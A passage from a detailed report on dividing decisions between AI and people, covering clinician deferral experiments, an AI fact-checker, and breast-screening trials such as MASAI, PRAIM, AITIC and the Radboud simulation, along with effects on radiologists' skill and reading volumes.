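- The AI handles some cases alone, radiologists handle others, and the two share the rest. The AI might clear normal screening results, for example.

Only the last is confidence-gated automation. Even there, the shared cases could bring back the difficulty Rajpurkar describes: "Radiologists don't know when to trust AI and when to trust themselves." He and Topol call for pilot programmes to test the proposal in real clinics.

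### Knowing that the AI has passed

People may treat a deferred case differently from one that no AI has seen. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*. In their experiment, 259 American clinicians read descriptions of hospital patients with severe breathing problems and decided whether to treat each patient for pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease. An AI gave a score for each condition, but one group saw a message that the model "defers to you" instead of scores likely to mislead them.

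For the conditions with misleading scores, clinicians chose correctly 62% of the time with no AI, 50% when they saw the scores, and 55% when the AI deferred. The gap between 55% and 62% could be chance, but clinicians withheld a needed treatment more often when the AI deferred (42% of the time, compared with 31% with no AI). They gave unnecessary treatment about equally often in both cases.

Some clinicians may have taken the missing score as a sign that the patient did not have the condition, even though all of them had confirmed that it did not mean this. The scores for the other conditions may also have distracted them, which could not happen if the AI withheld its whole assessment, as it might with a deferred mammogram. All the clinicians did the cases without AI first, so tiredness might also explain part of the difference. Missed treatments rose by 13 points among clinicians who had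 never used such a tool and by only 2 points among those who had, though the study was too small to compare the groups reliably.

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) simulated a rule that used the AI's answer when the AI clearly favoured one option and the person's answer otherwise. The rule had the highest accuracy on one task, but the people had given their answers while seeing the AI's probabilities throughout, so nobody had worked under the rule. Simulations that combine an AI's answers with answers people gave under other conditions may therefore not show how well a rule would work in practice. Agarwal and colleagues avoided this weakness by testing their policies on new participants.

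### When people choose what to hand over

In many systems, such as AI agents that book travel, the person decides which cases the AI gets. People can only choose by the features they notice, so when a group of cases looks alike to them, they either hand over all of them or keep all of them. Greenwood and colleagues show that the AI with the best overall accuracy may then be the wrong one to build.

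Suppose an AI has to set the highest price worth paying for a flight. For business trips, the right limit is always $200. For personal trips, it is $100 when the market is low and $140 when it is high. Business and personal trips are equally common, as are low and high markets. The traveller knows only the kind of trip, and the AI knows only the state of the market.

1. An AI designed to do as well as possible on all trips sets $150 in a low market and $170 in a high one, halfway between the right limits for the two kinds of trip.
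2. The traveller never uses it. She knows the business limit, and for personal trips her own guess of $120 is never more than $20 out, while the AI is out by $50 or $30.
3. An AI designed only for personal trips sets $100 or $140 and is always right about them. The traveller hands it every personal trip and sets the business limit herself, so the two of them make no mistakes.

The second AI would do worse than the first in a test on all trips. Greenwood and colleagues prove that the advantage of designing for the cases people hand over can be arbitrarily large. They also prove that finding the best design is computationally hard in general, although efficient methods exist when either the person or the AI observes only a few features. A developer can instead keep adjusting the AI to the cases people currently give it. This often worked well in the paper's simulations, but it could settle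 on a design that needed a large change to improve.

When the AI's own score decides which cases it clears, its accuracy on those cases also matters more than its average accuracy.

### A much better fact-checker

In the August 2026 version of their paper, Agarwal and colleagues estimated what would happen with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, with web search. They ran it on 5,000 of the statements and combined its probabilities with the V they had measured in 2024, without testing any new people.

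| | GPT-4o | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy if the AI decides everything | 73.3% | 86.4% |
| Accuracy if people decide everything and see the AI's probability | 74.1% | 83.0% |
| Accuracy with the best division of cases | 75.7% | 86.7% |
| Share of cases deferred under the best division | 45.5% | 13.9% |

With GPT-4o, people would check 455 of every 1,000 statements and add about 23 correct answers. With Sol, they would check 139 and add three or four. Sol rarely assigns a probability near 0.5, and most of the statements it would defer to people have probabilities near 0.33 or 0.69, where people and the AI are about equally accurate. An operator who had to pay for the checking might well automate everything.

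Requiring people to decide every case would add about eight correct answers per 1,000 with GPT-4o but lose 34 with Sol, because people would overrule the AI too often.

Sol is probably better than these figures suggest. Agarwal and colleagues checked 20 statements on which Sol disagreed with the official answer, and found that the official answer was wrong or ambiguous in 12. But the comparison is with amateurs who typically spent less than a minute on each statement. Professional fact-checkers would have a different V and might add more than the amateurs did.

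### If practice changes V

The method's main weakness is that it treats V as fixed. Agarwal and colleagues measured it in people with no training in the task, half of whom finished the first stage within 44 minutes. Their theory allows people to change their beliefs and effort in response to what the AI tells them, but it assumes that the same probability always leads to the same accuracy. That may be reasonable for a short online task, but in a profession the division of cases also determines what people practise on, and so perhaps how good they are a few years later.

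Suppose people's accuracy fell by four points at every value of x. Interpolating between the reported values of V suggests that the AI should then defer cases with probabilities between roughly 0.39 and 0.62, rather than between 0.33 and 0.69. An operator who measured V again would let the AI handle more cases, so people would get even less practice. If lack of practice had caused the decline, V could fall further, and the operator would automate still more after the next measurement. Each step would look right on the latest data, even if keeping more cases for people would have been better in the long run.

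V could also rise if people who spend all their time on uncertain cases get better at them, or if those who work with an AI for years learn when to follow it. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, which studies an AI that detects blood clots in the lungs in ordinary hospital use, found that the way radiologists worked with it changed over time and varied considerably from one radiologist to another. A planned analysis will estimate the effect on diagnostic skill.

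An operator could track such changes on the deferred cases by checking people's answers. It would need separate tests without the AI, like those Gan and Gan propose, to learn how well people could still handle the cases the AI clears.

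## Breast screening studies in which AI settles the clear cases

Researchers have tested ways of dividing breast screening work between AI and people, using professional readers and real patients. Their studies differ in how much they leave to the AI. In a Swedish trial, the AI only determined how many radiologists should read each mammogram. A Vara product certified in September 2026 can report a mammogram without anyone reading it.

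### One reader instead of two

MASAI, a Swedish trial, is the only one of these studies that assigned women at random. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report its final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial enrolled 105,934 women and assigned them to either standard double reading or reading with AI. In the AI group, one radiologist read the mammograms that the software rated low-risk, and two read the high-risk ones. The software also marked suspicious areas. MASAI tested whether an AI's score can pick out mammograms that need less human attention. It did not test confidence-gated automation, because the software never decided a case.

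The main outcome was the number of interval cancers in the next two years. The counts come from ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026).

| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
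| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

ecancer presents the interval cancers as a 12% reduction, which is stronger than the trial supports. MASAI set out to show that the rate with AI was at most 20% higher than without it. The confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the trial met its aim narrowly, but a difference of 11 cancers among more than 100,000 women could easily be chance. The same caution applies to the aggressive subtypes, of which there were 43 with AI and 59 without.

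The rise in sensitivity is less likely to be due to chance, but sensitivity can rise even if no interval cancers are prevented. It is calculated here as the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. If the AI group had also had 93 interval cancers, its sensitivity would still have been 78.4%. Radiologists with AI found 76 more cancers at screening, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the other extra cancers would probably have been found at the next screening, and some may never have harmed the woman. Results from later screening rounds should help to distinguish these two groups.

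Radiologists in the AI group did 44% less reading, according to an interim analysis from 2023. Going from two readers to one for every mammogram would save 50%, so nearly nine in ten mammograms must have had only one reader. Saving more than 50% would require leaving some mammograms unread by any radiologist.

Gommers told ecancer that the trial does not support replacing radiologists, because at least one radiologist still read every mammogram. The radiologists were moderately to highly experienced, and the trial took place in one country with one AI system and one type of mammography machine. Less experienced radiologists might do worse without a colleague's second reading.

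### Tagging examinations as normal

In PRAIM, the German study, the AI proposed a final answer for most examinations, but two radiologists still read each one. The software tagged the least suspicious examinations as normal in the radiologist's worklist. If a radiologist judged an examination normal but the AI rated it highly suspicious, a "safety net" alert marked the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to reconsider.

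*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* reports that screening detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women when at least one radiologist used the AI viewer and 5.7 when neither did. Recall rates were about equal, at 37.4 and 38.3 per 1,000.

In PRAIM, which was not randomised, 119 radiologists chose for each examination whether to use the AI viewer, and they could see the "normal" tag before choosing. Some used the AI viewer for examinations tagged "normal" and then switched to their usual software for the rest, partly because the AI viewer could not yet enlarge all four images at once. This left the comparison group with a disproportionate share of suspicious examinations.

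The researchers had not expected this and had to change their analysis. They gave most weight to examinations that were about equally likely to end up in either group, given the readers and the AI's tag. Before this correction, the detection rates were 6.4 and 6.0 per 1,000, so more than half of the reported difference depends on the correction. It seems reasonable, because the same method showed a difference of only 0.8% in a placebo comparison, where the AI could have had no effect.

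It is less clear how much the extra cancers matter. Detection rose by one cancer per 1,000 women, and about 0.6 of that increase was ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells that have not spread beyond a milk duct and in some women never would. The rise in invasive cancers, 0.4 per 1,000, could be due to chance. Follow-up over two to three years should show whether interval cancers fell.

The researchers also calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the examinations tagged as normal. Detection in the AI group would still have been 16.7% higher than in the comparison group, and recalls would have been 15.0% lower. At first sight, this suggests that leaving mammograms unread costs nothing. But the extra detection came from elsewhere:

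- Radiologists diagnosed 204 cancers after accepting a safety-net alert.
- They found 20 cancers among the 154,891 examinations tagged as normal in the AI group, all of which automatic clearing would have missed.

The safety net added far more cancer detections than clearing would have lost, so the total still rose. Without the safety net, clearing the same examinations would only have lost detections. The paper counts all 204 as cancers that radiologists would otherwise have missed, although the other reader may have flagged some of the examinations anyway.

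Finding those 20 cancers took about 310,000 readings and 1,905 recalls, or roughly 15,500 readings and 95 recalls per cancer. A programme willing to do at most 2,000 readings to avoid one missed cancer would no longer read every examination in this group. It might still read those closest to the threshold, where cancer is likely to be more common than in the group overall.

Radiologists who trusted the "normal" tag may have looked less carefully and missed more cancers. Among examinations tagged as normal, radiologists found one cancer per 7,700 examinations in the AI group and one per 4,300 in the comparison group. However, the gap is barely larger than chance would produce, the two groups contained different mixes of examinations, and radiologists in the AI group recalled slightly more of these women (1.2% compared with 1.1%).

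### Deciding only when certain

The Radboud researchers in the Netherlands simulated screening in which the AI could both clear women and recall them. They used half of 41,469 past examinations from Utrecht to choose their thresholds and tested the result on the other half.

They measured the AI's uncertainty as entropy, a quantity from information theory. If p is the AI's average probability that the most suspicious area in the images is cancer, then

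entropy = −p × log₂ p − (1 − p) × log₂ (1 − p)

Entropy is 1 when p is 50%, 0.72 when p is 20% or 80%, and 0.29 when p is 5% or 95%. Low entropy means the AI leans strongly one way or the other. Two radiologists read the examinations whose entropy is above a threshold. For the rest, the AI recalls the woman if its overall score is high and reports the examination as normal if the score is low.

With AI settling the clear cases, radiologists would have read 61.9% of examinations. According to RSNA, this approach would have found 6.6 cancers per 1,000 examinations, compared with 6.7 for double reading. It would have recalled about 24 women per 1,000, the same as double reading. Allegretto, in *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening*, gives these rates as percentages, which would mean recalling nearly a quarter of all women.

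Both accounts report the same accuracy for the AI. Its AUC was 0.96 on the examinations it was certain about and 0.87 on the others. Where it was certain, the AI caught 85.4% of cancers and double reading caught 88.9%, a difference that could be due to chance.

The AI did much worse when it had to decide every case. To find as many cancers as double reading, it had to recall 52.8 women per 1,000, more than twice as many as the radiologists did. This is because, among the uncertain examinations, the AI often gives a healthy breast a higher score than one with cancer, so it can catch the cancers only by using a low threshold for recall. More than 990 of every 1,000 women in this group are healthy, and a low threshold recalls many of them. Radiologists are better at telling which of these women have cancer, at least well enough to avoid most of the extra recalls.

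Using the overall score alone to clear low-risk examinations did not work well either. The researchers found that radiologists would still have had to read 91.1% of examinations to keep detection and recall at their usual levels.

Only one cancer found by screening would have been missed because the AI was confidently wrong. It was a ductal carcinoma in situ in a 52-year-old woman, and it appeared as small calcium deposits. The case was not obvious, since one of the original radiologists had called the mammogram normal and the other suspicious.

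The AI's entropy for that examination was 0.57, which the rule counted as certain. With a verdict of "normal", that entropy corresponds to a probability of cancer of about 13%. Fewer than one in 100 women screened has cancer, so a programme that took the 13% literally would not send the woman home. The AI's probabilities are evidently not calibrated to a screening population. They work here because they rank examinations usefully and the researchers chose the thresholds from results, so another programme could not simply copy those thresholds.

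Sarah Verboom, the study's lead researcher, told Allegretto that radiologists made more mistakes on the examinations the AI was unsure about, although the types of cancer were similar. Predictions based on radiologists' average performance will therefore overestimate their accuracy on the deferred cases. The Radboud simulation avoids that error by using the radiologists' actual decisions on each examination, but it assumes that they would have decided the same way with the other 38% removed from their work. Verboom's team plans a prospective study.

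The AI would have made about 19% of the recalls without a radiologist. Verboom noted that most women want at least one radiologist to read their mammogram, and suggested that radiologists could also review the AI's recalls. This would add little work, because fewer than five in every 1,000 examinations lead to such a recall.

### An AI strategy tested beside double reading

OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* describes AITIC, a Spanish trial of AI triage in routine breast screening. Between March 2022 and January 2024, 31,301 women took part at the screening unit in Córdoba. The AI gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. Under the AI strategy, examinations scoring 1 to 7 were classed as normal without a radiologist reading them, and two radiologists read the rest with the AI's help. Every examination also had standard double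 reading without AI, so the trial could compare the two strategies on the same women.

| | Standard double reading | AI strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Readings by radiologists | 62,602 | 22,768 |
| Cancers found | 198 | 228 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.3 | 7.3 |
| Women recalled | 4.8% | 5.5% |
| Women recalled who did not have cancer | 4.2% | 4.8% |

The AI strategy needed 63.6% fewer readings and found 15.2% more cancers, but it also recalled 14.8% more women. The researchers had set a limit of 5% on the increase in recalls beforehand, so the strategy failed that test, although Allegretto reports that it passed. About 13% of recalled women had cancer under either strategy.

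As in PRAIM, the AI could not have increased detection by clearing examinations. Radiologists had the AI's help with the examinations they read under the AI strategy but not under the standard one, which probably explains both the additional cancers detected and the additional recalls. AITIC therefore tested clearing and reading support together, so a hospital that bought only the clearing function could not expect to detect 15% more cancers.

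The two strategies together found 252 cancers. Both found 174 of them, the AI strategy alone found 54, and standard reading alone found 24. Of those 24, the AI had cleared 11 and deferred 13 to radiologists, who read them with AI support and did not recall the women.

Nine of the 11 cancers in cleared examinations came from tomosynthesis, a newer kind of mammography that combines X-rays from several angles into a stack of thin slices. This is about one cancer per 1,000 cleared tomosynthesis examinations, compared with about one per 5,400 for ordinary digital mammograms, which is close to the one per 5,800 in PRAIM. The numbers are small, and radiologists may simply find more subtle cancers with tomosynthesis, which would reveal more of the AI's mistakes. But using a single threshold for both kinds of examination could put one group of women at much higher risk than the average.

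The AI strategy's extra detection also came from ordinary mammograms, where it found 1.6 more cancers per 1,000 women and recalled an additional 1.3% of women. With tomosynthesis, detection and recall hardly changed, while the number of readings fell by 65.5%. Anyone who cares mainly about workload might prefer the tomosynthesis result.

*Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) reports that, in a Norwegian study of 30,724 tomosynthesis examinations, AI triage could have removed about 70% of the reading while missing 2.7% of the cancers that screening had found. This is a more favourable trade-off than in Córdoba, where the 11 cleared cancers were 5.6% of those that standard reading found. However, the Norwegian study was retrospective, so it shows what a threshold would have done to old examinations.

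### Nobody's mammogram went unread

The paired design protected the women in AITIC because two radiologists read every cleared mammogram under the standard strategy. Those readings revealed the 11 cancers. But because the women benefited from both strategies, the trial cannot show how many interval cancers the AI strategy alone would have left.

The reduction in reading is also a calculation. The two strategies together took 85,370 readings, so the trial gave the Córdoba radiologists more work.

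The other studies have the same limitation in different forms:

| Study | Who read the examinations the AI considered clear | Reduction in reading |
|---|---|---|
| MASAI | One radiologist | 44%, achieved |
| PRAIM | Two radiologists | 57%, calculated |
| Radboud | Two radiologists, when the women were originally screened | 38%, calculated |
| AITIC | Two radiologists, under the standard strategy | 64%, calculated |

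No woman in these studies was cleared by the AI alone. That was the ethical way to begin, and it gives fairly good estimates of how many visible cancers the AI would clear. But these studies can't show how women or radiologists are affected when nobody checks the images the AI clears.

A radiologist who reads a mammogram also notices if it is blurred or if part of the breast is missing. The AITIC researchers, quoted in Radiology Business' *Autonomous AI reduces radiologists' breast cancer screening workload in real-world setting*, say that programmes would need automatic image-quality checks and continuous monitoring of the AI's performance before they leave examinations unread.

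### Permission to leave mammograms unread

Vara's certificate of September 2026 allows its AI to clear examinations without a radiologist, an arrangement whose effects the trials only calculated. The certificate covers organised screening of women without symptoms, and The Next Web reports that it is for Class IIb under the European Union's Medical Device Regulation. At least one radiologist still reads every examination that the AI does not clear.

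The words "at least one" would allow a single radiologist to read the examinations that the AI does not clear. If a programme with double reading cleared 57% of its examinations, as PRAIM's tags would allow, and had one radiologist read the rest, the number of readings would fall by 78%. Neither PRAIM nor AITIC tested that combination, because both kept two readers for the examinations that the AI did not clear. *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, a simulation mostly by Vara employees, did pair the AI with one radiologist, but it compared the result with one radiologist reading alone, whereas a programme that now uses two readers needs a comparison with double reading.

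The certificate does not require anyone to use the product this way. AuntMinnieEurope's *Vara nets CE certification for autonomous breast screening AI triage* notes that the product's use depends on national guidelines, and Germany's binding guideline requires two radiologists. Vara says that screening programmes will not adopt it in clinical practice immediately. It expects the certificate to give guideline committees something to write rules about and to allow further research.

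The company's main evidence is PRAIM, whose authors include its chief technology officer. The Next Web points out that PRAIM tested AI-supported double reading, which differs from the use now certified. The calculation about unread examinations provides some evidence about the certified use, but the researchers did it after the fact, and it can't include cancers that both the AI and the radiologists missed.

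At Vara's scale, even a very low error rate would mean missed cancers every month. The company has published figures for its use in Germany ranging from 150,000 to more than 250,000 screenings a month. If AI cleared examinations at PRAIM's rate, radiologists would leave about 85,000 of the 150,000 unread each month, including about 15 with a cancer that they now find. The freed time might save more women than that if radiologists used it well, or if a shortage of readers would otherwise have delayed screening. The studies did not measure either of these effects.

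### Does a threshold carry over to another site?

Google's evaluation in the British National Health Service gives the most detailed account of a threshold failing in a new setting. Kelly and colleagues first tested the AI on stored mammograms from 115,973 women at five screening services. The AI caught 54.1% of all cancers diagnosed within 39 months, and the first human reader caught 43.7%. Both figures look low because the total includes cancers that appeared long after the examination. The AI detected a quarter of the interval cancers.

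The team also simulated replacing the second reader with the AI. Readings before arbitration, the step that settles disagreements, fell by 46.4%. Arbitration readings rose by 60.3%, from 7,740 to 12,408, so a smaller number of harder decisions offset part of the saving.

The later London deployment used a separate threshold for each of two services. Both thresholds recalled far too many women, as described earlier, and resetting them only partly worked:

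| | Service 1 | Service 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AI's recall rate, first threshold | 11.3% | 12.3% |
| Human first reader, same period | 3.8% | 5.3% |
| AI's recall rate, new threshold | 6.7% | 10.0% |
| Human first reader, same period | 4.7% | 4.7% |

The AI was meant to recall at most two percentage points more women than the first reader. It narrowly met this target at service 1, but at service 2 its recall rate was still more than five points above the first reader's.

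Kelly and colleagues suggest several causes. Human readers had become more selective, and the mix of women changed between the two periods. The services had also bought newer mammography machines. In the stored data, the AI had recalled 10.9% of women imaged on a newer Hologic model and 6.3% of those imaged on an older Hologic model, which was an early warning that newer machines might affect its recall rate.

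None of this affected patients, because the AI ran silently. Kelly and colleagues expect new thresholds to be enough for moderate changes in the images, but think larger changes may require retraining the AI.

Thresholds sometimes carry over better. PRAIM's researchers set theirs using earlier German screening data, aiming to tag 60% of examinations as normal and to trigger the safety net on 1.5%. Across 12 sites and five makes of machine, the AI tagged 56.7% as normal and triggered the safety net on 1.5%. It probably helped that the earlier data came from the same national programme. But a stable overall share does not prove that a threshold is safe everywhere. In the Swiss study, one make of machine accounted for most of the problems.

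Measuring sensitivity directly at each site takes a long time. Kelly and colleagues estimate that measuring it to within five percentage points requires 150 to 200 cancers found at screening, or about 10,000 to 15,000 examinations, for each group of interest. The median PRAIM site screened about 2,000 women a month, so one such measurement would take five to seven months, with radiologists reading every examination. If the site then bought a new machine, or Vara updated the AI, it might have to start again. The AI models used in PRAIM changed three times during the study.

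### Did reading with AI change the readers?

None of these studies measured how well radiologists read on their own after a period of working with AI. Gommers and colleagues report cancers, sensitivity and specificity, and MASAI's earlier publications also report workload. AITIC counted readings, cancers and recalls. PRAIM also recorded how long readings took, but did not test the readers. The Radboud study used decisions that radiologists had made without the AI. Readers never saw the output of Google's system, so it could not have affected them.

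PRAIM's design could hide a loss of skill, because the same radiologists typically read examinations both with and without the AI viewer. If using the viewer had made them worse at reading alone, they would have found fewer cancers in the comparison group, and the AI would have appeared more helpful than it was. The researchers describe the study as a learning phase and expect radiologists to work with the AI differently as they get used to it, so the results might improve or worsen with time.

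A study of how AI affects radiologists' skill would have to randomise radiologists or whole sites and test them without AI, before and after the study period, on mammograms with known outcomes. It should also include trainees, because MASAI's readers already had considerable experience, so its results can't show how someone learns to read mammograms when AI removes most of the normal ones.

A test at the end of these trials would not have settled the matter either, because the radiologists in MASAI, PRAIM and AITIC, between them, still read every normal mammogram. Radiologists lose that practice when a programme lets the AI clear normal mammograms.

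## What a caseload of difficult cases does to its readers

In exchange for that practice, radiologists save some time, but the share of reading time saved is smaller than the share of examinations cleared. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* reports that radiologists in PRAIM spent an average of 39 seconds on an examination tagged "normal" and 67 seconds on any other. Clearing the tagged examinations would remove 59% of the AI group's examinations but only about 46% of its reading time.

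Part of the gap between 39 and 67 seconds comes from the AI itself. Readers could see the tag and may have hurried, and the longer average includes examinations on which a safety-net alert made them look again. A programme that has never used AI might save somewhat more than 46%. A programme whose readers already have AI support has probably made some of that saving, because support speeds up the easy cases most. In *Impact of artificial intelligence support on accuracy and reading time*, radiologists read tomosynthesis examinations 11% faster with AI support, and 30% faster for those the AI scored lowest.

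Reading is also a small part of most breast radiologists' jobs. Hovda, Holen and Hofvind (2026), in *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*, collected the times of 438,484 readings in Norway's national programme. The median was 25 seconds, but a minority took far longer, which raised the mean to 41. Even allowing a minute for each, they estimated that reading took 6.5 person-years in 2024, or 9% of the 70.7 radiologist posts at the country's breast centres. Examining the women who were recalled, at about an hour each, took another 6.2 person-years.

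Hovda and colleagues calculated that replacing one of the two readers with AI would save 3.3 person-years. We can estimate from their figures that using AI to clear cases would save Norway about 4.1 person-years, or 6% of its posts, if it removed 63.6% of readings, as in the Spanish trial, and all readings took equally long. But each additional percentage point on the recall rate would add about two person-years of work. The Spanish strategy recalled 0.7 points more women, which would offset a third of the saving, and a rise of just over two points would offset all of it.

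### Rare cancers are easier to miss

People are more likely to miss what they are searching for when it is rare, even when they can look for as long as they like. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites a laboratory version of airport baggage screening in which the miss rate quadrupled when the share of bags with a target fell from 50% to 1%.

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested the effect on radiologists at work. Over nine months, they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal workload of 14 radiologists at an American hospital. Later, six of the radiologists read all 100 in a laboratory session of about three hours. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% in the laboratory. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that had been missed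 in the clinic. False alarms rose from 20% in the clinic to 27% in the laboratory, a difference that could be due to chance.

Readers can miss fewer cancers by getting better at telling them apart from healthy tissue, which raises d′, or by calling an image suspicious on less evidence, which also produces more false alarms. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people demanded much more evidence before reporting one, but d′ showed no consistent change.

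The Boston radiologists fit this pattern only partly. Their error rates imply a d′ of about 1.4 in the clinic and 1.8 in the laboratory. If they had only lowered their threshold, false alarms would have risen to about 42%. Something else about the laboratory session may have helped them, perhaps knowing that they were in a study, though Evans and colleagues would have expected more motivation in the clinic, where the patients seemed real.

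If clearing normal mammograms affects readers as higher prevalence did in the experiments, radiologists should miss fewer of the remaining cancers and recall more of the remaining healthy women. But the experiments changed prevalence far more than clearing would. In PRAIM, cancer occurred in 6.2 of every 1,000 examinations overall and in 14.2 of every 1,000 not tagged "normal", an increase of less than one percentage point. In the comparisons that Caruso and colleagues analysed, prevalence differed by 25 to 48 points. Evans and colleagues raised prevalence from about 0.3% to 1% by inserting their test cases, and considered this increase too small to matter.

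That may be too dismissive. In signal detection theory, the best threshold for reporting a target depends on the odds that one is present. Going from 1% to 50% multiplies those odds by 99, and clearing in PRAIM would multiply them by 2.3. On a logarithmic scale, the second change is a little under a fifth of the first, so a modest effect is plausible. Caruso and colleagues instead found that the effect varied roughly linearly with the percentage, which would make it tiny here, but few of their studies went below 1%. They also found larger shifts when people were told after every image whether they had been right, which screening readers are not. There were also signs that small studies had exaggerated the effect.

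### Would readers recall too many women?

*Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) came closer to testing AI triage. Three Swedish radiologists read old mammograms from 758 women, half of whom had cancer, without knowing the proportion. As in a screening programme, there were two independent readings and a discussion of anything suspicious. Six weeks later the radiologists read the same images with an AI's scores and marks.

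| | Cancers recalled | Healthy women correctly cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Original screening | 61% | 98% |
| Study, without AI | 81% | 67% |
| Study, with AI | 75% | 86% |

Prevalence was not the only difference between the first two rows, so it may not explain all of the large gap between them. The original readers were different people who knew the women's biopsy history, and the study radiologists had no earlier mammograms for comparison. d′ also fell from about 2.4 to 1.3, whereas a change of threshold alone would have left it unchanged.

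Access to earlier mammograms greatly affects how radiologists read the sort of image that an AI defers. Martiniussen, Bergan and colleagues (2026), in *High risk score of breast cancer by artificial intelligence (AI)*, examined 120 Norwegian mammograms that two AI models had placed in their most suspicious 5%, all from women who stayed free of cancer for years. Most of the AI marks were on small calcium deposits. Two radiologists, who knew that none of the women had cancer, rated 93% of the images as normal when they could see earlier mammograms and only 58% when they could not. A lack of earlier mammograms could therefore explain many of the Swedish false alarms.

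The last row of the table points to a different influence, the AI's threshold. It had been set for ordinary screening, and the radiologists' own thresholds moved towards it. With the AI's help, they missed 39 cancers they had previously found and found 16 they had previously missed. If a programme shows readers the AI's score on deferred cases, the score could offset part of any effect of the higher prevalence. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues doubt that anyone can predict the combined effect, and recommend monitoring readers closely instead.

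Studies of AI triage have not found the expected surge in recalls. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a meta-analysis, found that triage reduced recalls by 11% and left cancer detection unchanged. However, clearing a mammogram also removes any false alarm that a radiologist would have raised on it. In PRAIM, 16% of all recalls came from examinations with the "normal" tag, so total recalls could fall by 11% even if radiologists recalled slightly more of the other women. A simulation that reuses old decisions can't detect such an increase. The Spanish trial did find more recalls, but AI support could explain them. Studies have therefore largely not tested how the prevalence that clearing would produce affects readers of deferred cases.

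The same effect could weaken the checks on cleared cases. If PRAIM is a guide, someone rereading a random sample of them would find cancer in about one in 5,800, far below the ordinary rate, and so would reasonably expect to find none. An auditor could add old mammograms with known cancers to the sample, but this may not help much. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found in a simulated screening experiment that such insertions did not improve sensitivity over double reading. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes laboratory work in which bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, did increase detection, but also false alarms.

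### Too few examinations to keep everyone in practice

Many screening programmes require each reader to read a minimum number of mammograms a year. England's minimum is 5,000, according to *Guidance on reporting breast images from home*, which the government updated in August 2025. The European Commission's *European guidelines on breast cancer screening and diagnosis* suggest between 3,500 and 11,000, but rate the evidence as very uncertain. The American minimum is much lower, at 960 in two years, according to eCFR's *Quality standards*.

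Suppose a programme screens 100,000 women a year and two people read each mammogram. The 200,000 readings are enough for at most 40 readers to meet the English minimum. If AI removes 63.6% of them, the remaining 72,800 are enough for at most 14.

| Rule | Minimum readings per year | Most readers before | Most readers after |
|---|---|---|---|
| England | 5,000 | 40 | 14 |
| European guidelines | 3,500 | 57 | 20 |
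| United States, with one reader per mammogram | 480 | 208 | 75 |

These are upper limits, and a programme with 12 busy readers could keep all 12. But the English limit is close to actual practice. *Optimum screening mammography reading volumes* (2021) covers 759 readers in England over three years, who typically read about 5,500 women's mammograms a year. About 42% read fewer than 5,000, so the programme was already struggling to meet its own minimum.

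Small centres would have the most trouble. The smallest in Norway screened 5,635 women in 2024. At two readings each, that makes 11,270 readings, enough for two readers at the English minimum. A 63.6% cut would leave about 4,100, too few for even one reader. Such a centre would have to send its images elsewhere or share readings with a neighbour. England already allows services to help one another, but *Implementing remote image reading in the NHS Breast Screening Programme* requires that readers at the helping service still meet the minimum.

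It is less clear how much accuracy a programme would lose by ignoring the minimum. If all 40 readers stayed, each would read 1,820 mammograms a year. The English study estimated the performance of readers at several volumes:

| Readings per year | Women recalled | Recalled women who had cancer | Cancers found per 1,000 women |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 5.8% | 12.9% | 7.6 |
| 5,000 | 5.3% | 14.4% | 7.6 |
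| 10,000 | 4.5% | 17.0% | 7.7 |

Readers with low volumes found as many cancers as other readers but recalled more healthy women. Results elsewhere are mostly similar. Norwegian data on 121 radiologists suggested an optimum between 4,000 and 10,000 readings a year, mainly because radiologists in that range raised fewer false alarms. AuntMinnieEurope's *Is there a sweet spot for mammography volume* reports that sensitivity in those data rose only slightly with volume. In Quebec, radiologists who read at least 4,000 a year were more accurate than those who read 500 to 999, again because they raised fewer false alarms. A Scottish study found no relationship with volume, but it had only 37 readers.

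None of this proves that volume makes readers better, because programmes may give more work to people who are already good at it, and the English study could not adjust for years of experience. The readers studied also all had an ordinary mix of cases, whereas the 1,820 mammograms would contain nearly all the cancers that used to be spread among 5,000. If the AI cleared the same share of cancers as in Spain, each of the 40 readers would see about 29 a year instead of 31, so a minimum based on cancers would be almost as easy to meet as before. But the benefit of volume seems to lie in learning to recognise healthy breasts, and clearing takes away that practice. It is an open question whether plainly normal images teach as much as doubtful ones.

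A programme that shrank to 14 readers would also have to consider what happens if the AI fails. Full double reading would give each of them about 14,300 readings a year, well above the European guideline's upper limit. At a minute per reading, the extra work comes to about three hours a week. Fitting that into a full clinic schedule would be hard but possible, provided that the 14 can still read ordinary mammograms at that speed. Bringing back former readers would take longer. An American radiologist who has fallen below the minimum must read up to 240 examinations under supervision before working alone again, which also requires an available supervisor.

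### Relief, strain and payment per scan

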